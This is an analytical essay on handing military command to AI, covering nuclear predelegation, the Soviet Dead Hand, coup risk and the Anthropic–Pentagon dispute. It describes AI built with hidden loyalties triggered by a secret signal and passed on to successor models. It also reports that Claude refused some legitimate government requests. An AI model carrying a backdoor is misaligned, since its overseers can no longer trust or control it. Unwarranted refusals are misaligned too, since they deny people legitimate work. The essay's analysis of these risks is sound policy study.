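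Eisenhower worried about the wording throughout. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving the power to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that a fast response might need more delegation. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that the instructions would leak and that allies might restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. To keep the instructions secret, Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them, and each would certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

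The commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could act if a submarine launched missiles at the United States, if an enemy attacked a major American force or mounted a major assault where large American forces were stationed abroad, or if a nuclear attack struck the United States. Their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or someone empowered to act for the president. A February 1957 draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, would also have limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the president.

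This resembles the order for the drones in the valley in some respects. It names the triggers, limits the force and ends when a superior comes back into contact. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also told the commander to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

The triggers were much broader than a nuclear attack, however. Burr points out that they generally did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet-led tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the European commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. To prevent such a disaster, Eisenhower relied on the people who held the authority. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet them and make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the instructions.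 Engineers could give an AI director the text of such instructions, but they would have much more trouble testing whether it understood the intent behind them.

According to the National Security Archive, presidents were willing to authorise almost automatic use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, but tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances. The Pentagon's present exemption for supervised weapons that protect bases also sets looser rules for defence than for attack. A chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* applies the precedent to computer networks, where defenders may also need advance authority because an attack leaves no time to ask for it.

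No commander ever used the authority Eisenhower delegated, but no nuclear attack ever put the president out of reach, so the arrangement was never tested in the situation it was made for. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson appear to have continued the policy, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported in 1998, citing unnamed sources, that parts of it still existed. Officially, only the president can now order the use of American nuclear weapons, according to CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*.

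### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet leaders feared "decapitation", a sudden strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that the fear grew in the late 1970s as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official, thought the Pershings could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

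Soviet engineers responded with Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, which was designed to send the launch order by rocket. If a nuclear attack destroyed the radio stations and telephone lines, a few heavily protected command rockets could still take off, fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order to the surviving missiles. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) draws on interviews with the system's designers and operators to describe a test on 13 November 1984. The General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent an order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one of them launched toward a target area in Kamchatka, in the far east.

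According to Blair, missiles in silos and on lorries would have fired on the rocket's signal without any action by their crews, even if the officers beside them objected. He noted that the American equivalent had "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". Automation allowed the Soviet leaders to prepare for their own deaths without giving dozens of colonels the power to start a war.

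Accounts differ on the step before the command rockets launched. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) summarizes a 1992 interview in which Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, described that step. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Hoffman's version.

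| Account | Who switched the system on | What it had to detect | Who launched the command rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair | The General Staff, by sending part of the unlock codes | Nuclear explosions nearby and a break in contact with the General Staff | The machinery, with a small team carrying out mechanical procedures |
| Korobushin, in Hines and colleagues | Someone, but only in a crisis | A combination of light, radioactivity and pressure | The machinery, with no need for anyone to push a button |
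| Hoffman, in Warrior Maven | "Higher authority", in advance | Signs of nuclear strikes in the ground and the loss of all communications | Duty officers in a deep bunker, who could choose to launch |

All three agree that people switched the system on, and that the final orders would reach the missiles automatically. They disagree about whether the people in the bunker could refuse. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had served in the missile forces and the General Staff, supported Hoffman's version. He told Wired magazine that the system passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Blair's version may be closer to Hoffman's than it looks, because a team whose mechanical work was essential could have refused to do it. Korobushin's version gives the crew no such choice, but it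 comes from an interviewer's notes of one conversation.

Yarynich believed that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that the country would still retaliate if the warning proved true. Without it, the leader might feel forced to launch before the supposed missiles arrived. This is the best argument for nuclear automation, because the machine gives people more time to think.

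The off switch also mattered, because a system that is on for less time has fewer chances to act on a false report. Suppose a sensor network wrongly reported an attack on one night in a thousand. The chance of at least one false report would be about 31 percent over a year, but 1 percent over a ten-night crisis. These figures are invented, and they assume that false reports are no more likely in a crisis than at other times. Blair, however, warned that the risk of an accidental launch clearly increased in a crisis. The American research institute RAND lists a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand among three paths to an inadvertent nuclear war.

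Perimeter was flawed as a deterrent because it became widely known in the West only in 1993, and a machine cannot deter an enemy that has never heard of it. Eisenhower's secret instructions had a similar problem, although Moscow may have guessed at them. Anyone who wants an AI director to discourage attacks on the base commander would have to tell the enemy about it, which would give the enemy a reason to look for ways to deceive the AI.

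The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin urged officials that year to keep upgrading nuclear command and control. Outsiders do not know what the present system can do without people.

### The false alarm of 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel of the air defence forces, was the duty officer in the bunker that received the warning. He had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. No missiles came, and investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

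Petrov later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also admitted that he had been far from certain. The false alarm came at a bad time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. The History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* cites a speech in which Yuri Andropov, the KGB head who later became Soviet leader, made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the agency's main objective from 1981.

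It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though he is often credited with doing so. He could not launch anything himself. Korobushin said that Soviet commanders did not treat a satellite warning as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 16 minutes later, and radar would have found none. But frightened leaders might not have waited. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, still considered a launch after a false alarm or misread warning one of the serious risks of the Russian and American arsenals.

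Petrov's judgment is good evidence for keeping people involved, because he used knowledge about American strategy that was not part of the alarm. Engineers could have written a rule that five missiles do not make a first strike, but they had not foreseen the clouds and might not have foreseen the need for that rule. The case also shows the value of a second kind of sensor, which an automatic system can have. Even if Perimeter had been in service and switched on, it would not have reacted to Petrov's alarm, because it had to detect explosions first. An officer with less confidence than Petrov might also have passed the warning on.

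### Smaller stakes

Supporters of automatic weapons at an ordinary base reply that none of their mistakes could end a civilisation. A simple sum shows why this matters. Let *M* be the harm from firing by mistake and *H* the harm from failing to fire at a real attacker. Firing causes less expected harm when the probability that the attacker is real exceeds

*M / (M + H)*

If a missile that gets through would kill 50 people at the base, and a mistaken shot would kill the two crew members of a friendly jet, the threshold is 2 in 52, or about 4 percent. For nuclear retaliation it is close to certainty. A mistaken launch could kill millions, while holding back after a real attack would cost far fewer additional lives, since the bombs would already have fallen. (The law of war does not let commanders settle everything with a sum like this, especially when civilians may be the targets.)

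The reply is therefore strong for interceptors but weaker for the strike drones. If destroying a lorry would save ten people and a mistake would kill ten farm workers, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and waiting for a better look may do very little harm. The drones also do not always need to act fast. If the base hid half of them elsewhere and let a deputy take command, it could strike back the next morning, after a human had thought about it. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode with the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discusses why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. One likely reason is that the United States keeps much of its arsenal on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find.

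A conflict with smaller stakes can also escalate if drones keep fighting after their commander dies, because they cannot accept a surrender or learn of a ceasefire. They might also hit a site that another country needs for its nuclear forces. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that autonomous weapons could attack such sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. He writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, although an Indian air marshal denied hitting one suspected nuclear site. A base near a nuclear-armed neighbour would need limits on where its drones could go, and those limits would matter most after the base lost contact with headquarters.

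### Commitments on human control of nuclear weapons

Governments that disagree about autonomous drones have more readily promised human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

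The statement with China covers less than the 2022 commitment because it mentions the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind it. If an AI combined the satellite warnings, discarded the doubtful ones and gave the president four minutes to choose between two options, a human would still have made the decision. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that AI could cause escalation in this way even with people in the loop, because errors can spread unnoticed through complex systems.

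Congress adopted a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" when informing and executing such decisions. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists these statements and those of other governments. China's white paper of November 2025 says that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and keep weapons under their control. Russia reported in 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it opposes including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*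 (2026) reports that India repeated in October that humans should make the decision.

Perimeter is a useful test of this language. If the General Staff switches it on in a crisis and it then runs automatically, Russia could claim that human judgment had played the decisive role. Such a system would be much harder to reconcile with the American promise, since no human would take part in executing the order.

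Nuclear powers have been less willing to accept rules set by others. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt resolution 80/23, which demands human control and oversight where AI enters nuclear command systems. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that no nuclear weapons state supported the resolution. In May 2026 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

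The commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was already integral to their mission of analysing large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think the Pentagon has nonetheless given nuclear uses of AI less priority than planning, intelligence and office work. In November, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observed that governments had readily disavowed machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but had not formally committed to renouncing them.

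Two experts in a dialogue between American and Chinese institutions have proposed rules that would also apply to some non-nuclear forces. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported in September 2026 that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants to forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those systems. Neither government had endorsed the proposals at the time. Under Jiang's rule, an AI director with only conventional drones could still fight autonomously after its commander's death, but it would have to identify any radar or radio mast that belonged to the enemy's nuclear forces and avoid attacking it.

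## The view that the main danger is who controls the machines

People who debate human approval, preset limits and full autonomy usually assume that whoever commands the force is entitled to command it. Some researchers worry more that a plotter could take over the force, or that a lawful leader could use it to stay in power unlawfully. Most officers would welcome an AI director that carried out every order exactly, but such a system would also be very useful in a coup.

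### Soldiers as a check on rulers

A ruler who wants to arrest members of parliament needs people to do it, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check. A plotter does not need the support of soldiers and officials if machines can do their work. A very small group, perhaps a single person, could then seize power even in an established democracy. The machines would not need to outnumber the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

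The argument concerns forces more automated than any governments have made public. At the example base, human crews fuel and arm the drones, and a crew that learned the target was the capital could refuse to load them. That check weakens if the drones are kept loaded all night and disappears if machines do the loading.

Human refusal is also an unreliable safeguard. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. A court-martial sent him to prison, and other officers led the army in. Soldiers who can disobey a tyrant can also overthrow an elected government, as colonels and generals have often done. A force that obeyed only the constitutional authorities would have prevented those coups. Obedient machines therefore reduce the danger from mutinous officers but increase the danger from whoever holds the highest office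 or has the password to command them.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and theft

Davidson and his co-authors call an AI system loyal to someone if it reliably serves that person's interests, whether or not it feels anything. This loyalty can be open. For example, a president might order that the AI director take instructions from the president personally, and explain that this saves time in a crisis. Engineers would have nothing to hide, but any officer who objected would have to defy the president.

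A developer could instead build in a hidden loyalty, so that the software would behave normally in every test but obey the developer when it received a secret signal. If the signal were a code of 12 letters, there would be about 95,000 trillion possibilities, and a tester trying a million a second would need some 3,000 years to go through them all. Testers would have to look for the loyalty by examining the training data or the software's inner workings. The report warns that AI systems that help build their successors could pass a hidden loyalty on to them.

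An outsider might also steal control, for example by breaking into the server that sends out updates. The report treats hacking as part of a wider danger that a few officials or company leaders will have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

Checking credentials would stop the colonel from the neighbouring brigade, but it is not enough in these cases. The president has genuine credentials, stolen credentials look genuine, and an AI with a hidden loyalty may bypass the check altogether.

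### Consent from several people

One remedy is to require several people to consent to certain orders, such as sending drones against targets inside the country, changing who may command the AI director or turning off its record-keeping. As an invented example, suppose three officers hold keys, and each has a 90 percent chance of being reachable when a lawful order comes and a 5 percent chance of joining a plot, independently of the others.

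| Keys needed | Chance that a lawful order goes through | Chance that plotters have enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 14% |
| Any two | 97% | 0.7% |
| All three | 73% | About 0.01% |

Requiring two keys instead of one reduces reliability only slightly and makes a plot about 20 times less likely to succeed. This estimate assumes that the three officers act independently, but a president who appoints all of them can choose accomplices or replace anyone who refuses. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. For the gravest orders, at least one key should therefore belong to somebody the leader cannot dismiss, such as a judge, although a judge may be hard to reach at night.

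Joint consent takes too long for interceptors when an officer has six seconds for each shot. The delay matters much less for an order to change who commands the machines. If the base commander has just been killed, a deputy may need control at once, but headquarters can name the deputy beforehand.

### Separate teams and independent logs

A supplier that builds the AI director, updates it and keeps engineers at the base could install a hidden loyalty in it. To prevent this, the government could have one organisation build the software and another test and sign each update, and bar the officers who command the force from altering it. Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three suppliers each provided the software for 20 of the base's 60 drones, a corrupt supplier would control only 20. Splitting the software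 this way would achieve little if one supplier's AI director still commanded all 60.

Separation slows repairs. If the enemy learns how to blind the drones' cameras and engineers write a fix in two hours, the drones stay vulnerable for another three days while the fix is independently tested. An emergency procedure would shorten the wait, but plotters could also use it by declaring an emergency.

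An independent logging system would send a copy of every order and update to an office outside the commander's control, perhaps one that answers to the legislature. Investigators could then find out who removed a limit and when. Drones may reveal their position if they transmit logs in flight, but if they store the logs until landing, a crash can destroy them. Logs also can't block an order. They may deter an officer from giving an illegal one, unless the officer expects to control the courts afterwards.

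### A machine that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes that developers design AI agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders, as a soldier can. The paper calls an agent that would break the law for its user an "AI henchman". It argues that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, and considers this especially important for agents that exercise government power.

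Military law already contains a limited version of this idea. American soldiers may presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. An AI that directed forces under the same rule would refuse to bomb the parliament but would carry out an attack whose legality competent lawyers might dispute.

Officers have good reasons to object to machines that can refuse orders. A refusal during a battle may get people killed, and an enemy who knows the machine's rules can exploit them by painting a red cross on a launcher. Wrong refusals could easily outnumber right ones. Suppose a force receives 10,000 lawful orders for every unlawful one. Software that wrongly refuses 1 percent of lawful orders would disobey 100 lawful orders to prevent at most one crime. If it refused only in the clearest cases, and was wrong about one lawful order in 10,000, it would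 wrongly refuse about one order for each unlawful order received, but it would miss the less obvious crimes.

Current AI models sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, but a base under attack could not wait for a supplier's fix.

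Supporters can reply that a refusal need not be final. The machine could hold a suspect order and send it to a second officer who does not report to the first. Interceptors could be exempt, since orders to shoot down incoming missiles would rarely help anyone seize power. The machine should also only decline orders, because software that attacked officers it considered criminals would be more dangerous than the crimes it was trying to prevent. With those limits, the check would mainly delay unusual orders, and most of those allow time for a second opinion.

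A harder question is whose interpretation of the law the machine should follow. A president planning to arrest the opposition can first sign an emergency decree, and government lawyers can declare it valid months before a court rules on it. A machine that accepted the lawyers' opinion would be a weak check on the president. If it relied on its training instead, the engineers who trained it would have influenced which orders the army could carry out.

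### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking that kind of power over the armed forces. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes both sides' emails and memos and sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

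Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued by email that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

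Amodei declined, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth wrote that the company's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei had written the day before that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the exceptions he wanted "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

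Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. A supporting memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The evidence did not support the fear that Anthropic could control the model remotely. According to Lin's order, once Anthropic has handed over the model, the company cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what the department asks it. A deployed model changes only when a new version replaces it, and the department and its cloud suppliers test each version first. The two prohibitions were terms in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

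Michael's claim about a December 2025 meeting describes something closer to a real override. He declared that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. A base facing 30 incoming missiles could not make that call in time, although shooting down missiles with nobody aboard might not count as lethal autonomous warfare. Lin treated the remark as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

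### Two rulings on two laws

The government had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one designation while the case went on, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported.

Lin ruled on the other on 27 August, mostly for Anthropic. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. The department remained free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal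 Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns Anthropic's conduct, not its motives. They thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract.

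By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied instead on the company's role in training the model, its theoretical ability to supply updates and some past refusals. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

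On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court did not appear to have decided by early December. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest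 of the government.

In November, Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk on CNBC. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost and therefore a weak source, quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms banned battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans would be broader than the two in Lin's order. The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. If that report is right, Anthropic's objections did not stop the department from using a model it already had.

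People who fear AI-enabled coups have reasons to sympathise with both sides. One use that Anthropic refused to allow, mass surveillance of citizens, would help a leader stay in power unlawfully. But nobody elected Anthropic, and Davidson and his co-authors count the leaders of AI companies among the possible plotters. A company can use the same kind of training to give a model an openly declared refusal or a secret loyalty, and a customer who cannot inspect the training has to trust the company to say which one it installed.

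### A ban on vendors' overrides

In June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, the White House issued NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on military and intelligence AI. One clause requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. No one may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. They may grant waivers of up to a year.

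The wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether the government can approve a supplier's off switch. The memorandum's phrase about approval seems to apply only to modifications, but in the fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it also applies to disabling and degrading.

The clause has a strong military justification. A base commander cannot plan a defence around software that a company might withdraw during a war. Soldiers would bear the consequences of that decision, which would be made by executives whom voters cannot remove. A remote switch would also be a target, because an enemy who bribed one employee or broke into the company's network could disable every base that used the software.

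Critics doubt that the government will restrain itself once suppliers can no longer restrain it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. There is also a practical objection. If the maker of the AI director discovered after delivery that the software mistook school buses for launchers, the company could warn the Pentagon but could not stop the software itself. That limitation seems acceptable if someone at the Pentagon responds to the warning quickly, but the memorandum sets no deadline for a response.

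The clause does not protect against a leader who makes the machines personally loyal, because the government can approve that modification. It also does little about a hidden loyalty installed before delivery. Only the rigorous testing required elsewhere in the memorandum might detect that.

The memorandum's effect on law-following AI is unclear. A refusal that the supplier trained into the software could count as a capability to prevent the software's use. But the memorandum also calls for AI systems to operate lawfully, so an agency could specify the refusals itself and have the supplier build them. The army would then know in advance which orders the machine would refuse, although the officials who wrote the specification could later delete it.

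### Replaceable models and contestable answers

A government could also depend less on any one supplier. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) defines "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over six parts of an AI-supported decision: which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles each task, when versions change, what the system refuses, what it records and who gives final approval. An army can have a human in the loop and still lack this control if a supplier's model determines which options the human sees.

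They describe several ways a supplier can influence an army without giving orders, and even without bad intentions. It can build refusals into the model, change it, threaten to withdraw it or keep its workings secret. Staff may also get used to what a dominant model will and will not do, and plan accordingly.

Their remedy is to treat commercial models as replaceable parts inside software that the state owns. At the example base, models from two companies might each propose a plan for the drones. The state's software would convert both plans to a common format, check them against the commander's limits and record which model and version produced each one. An officer could then reject either plan without stopping the system, which is what Wei and Shu mean by making outputs contestable. They would also forbid a model's output from triggering an attack directly. That rule suits planning and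 most strikes, but in missile defence it would bring back human approval for every shot.

Wei and Shu suggest asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The Pentagon's experience suggests that replacing a supplier could be hard. Trump's order allowed up to six months to phase out Claude, and a later memo gave offices 180 days to remove it. A base could switch models during an attack only if it had a spare it had already tested, and one model's test results are of little use in predicting how another will interpret the same order.

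The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu report no experiment. They are promoting their own design, the Energetic Paradigm, but withhold its inner workings as trade secrets, even though their paper is about not depending on suppliers' secrets. They concentrate on protecting the state from companies. Their design gives the state control over refusals, records and final approval, so a president who controlled the office that ran the software could change all three.

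## Can people supervise an automatic defence in the time available?

The four views of command disagree partly about how much a person can do in the minutes before a missile arrives. A fixed defence has little need of full autonomy if an officer can check each shot, but if the officer can only press a button when a prompt appears, human approval adds little except delay. Armies and navies have used automatic air defences for decades, so there is evidence on this question, although much of it comes from accidents.

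### A sum for the example base

In an example with invented figures, 30 cruise missiles fly towards a base at 250 metres a second, so low over the sea that the radar detects them only at 30 kilometres, 120 seconds before they arrive. The software needs 10 seconds to establish their tracks, and an interceptor launched in the last 30 seconds would be too late. That leaves 80 seconds for decisions. An officer who takes 8 seconds over each missile can approve shots at only 10 of them, so the base fires nothing at the other 20.

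*shots approved = (distance ÷ speed − tracking time − last useful launch) ÷ time per decision*

Drones flying at 50 metres a second take 600 seconds to cover the same distance. That leaves 560 seconds for decisions, enough for the officer to approve 70 shots. If 30 drones came, the officer could check every one and spend more than twice as long on each. The base would have to change how it makes decisions to defend against the missiles.

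| How the base decides | Time for each decision | Missiles it can fire at |
|---|---|---|
| One officer approves each shot | 8 seconds | 10 of 30 |
| Three officers share the missiles | 8 seconds | All 30, with no time for second shots |
| One officer approves the whole raid | 20 seconds, once | All 30, with 60 seconds to spare |
| One officer approves 27 clear cases together and three doubtful ones singly | 20 seconds for the group and 20 for each doubtful case | All 30 |

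Approving the whole raid saves the most time, but the officer then has to judge whether all 30 tracks are hostile. If each track has a 1 percent chance of being a friendly aircraft, the chance that at least one of the 30 is friendly is about 26 percent. An officer who studies one track for 8 seconds may notice that it is climbing, but would probably miss this when looking at 30 tracks for 20 seconds.

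Setting aside the doubtful tracks works as a compromise only if the software assigns low confidence to the tracks it is likely to misidentify. If it labels a friendly jet as a missile with high confidence, it groups the jet with the 27 clear cases.

Real crews have sometimes had longer. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another, though a crew can respond only after its radar finds the missile. By the slides' estimate, a missile that got through could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft could kill fewer than ten, so crews had a reason to fire when in doubt.

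### Who turns on the automatic mode

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded skies where targets are much easier to misidentify.

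When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the system's automatic mode. Crews began to use it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missile interceptions were too fast and complicated for a person to direct. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, believed the apparent success made the Army trust the mode too much. He also criticised the mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence the software.

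Patriot crews do not make the final decision on when to shoot. Their units are under the operational control of the Air Force, which withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, after the friendly-fire losses of 2003. A crew then needed specific permission for each engagement, and Hawley thought a ballistic missile often gave too little warning to get it. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

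Aegis, the air defence system on many American warships, gives operators finer control. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a total weapon system "from detection to kill" whose radar can track more than 100 targets. According to a Navy training text from Integrated Publishing, operators control its programs with "doctrine statements", which set parameters for the tactical situation. For example, a statement might let the ship fire automatically at fast, low objects heading straight for it, and leave everything else to the crew.

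The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, a slide from a Navy officers' course, leaves automatic engagement to "command discretion". Its notes add that the crew must still take some action before anything can fire. Integrated Publishing's *Close-In Weapons Subsystem* lists an automatic and a manual mode for the gun that ships use against missiles that get past their other defences.

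A captain who writes a narrow doctrine statement in the afternoon may exercise more judgment over what the system fires at that night than an officer who answers 30 prompts in 80 seconds. This supports having commanders set limits beforehand. But a limit such as "missiles only" works only if the software identifies missiles correctly.

### Patriot in 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight interceptions succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

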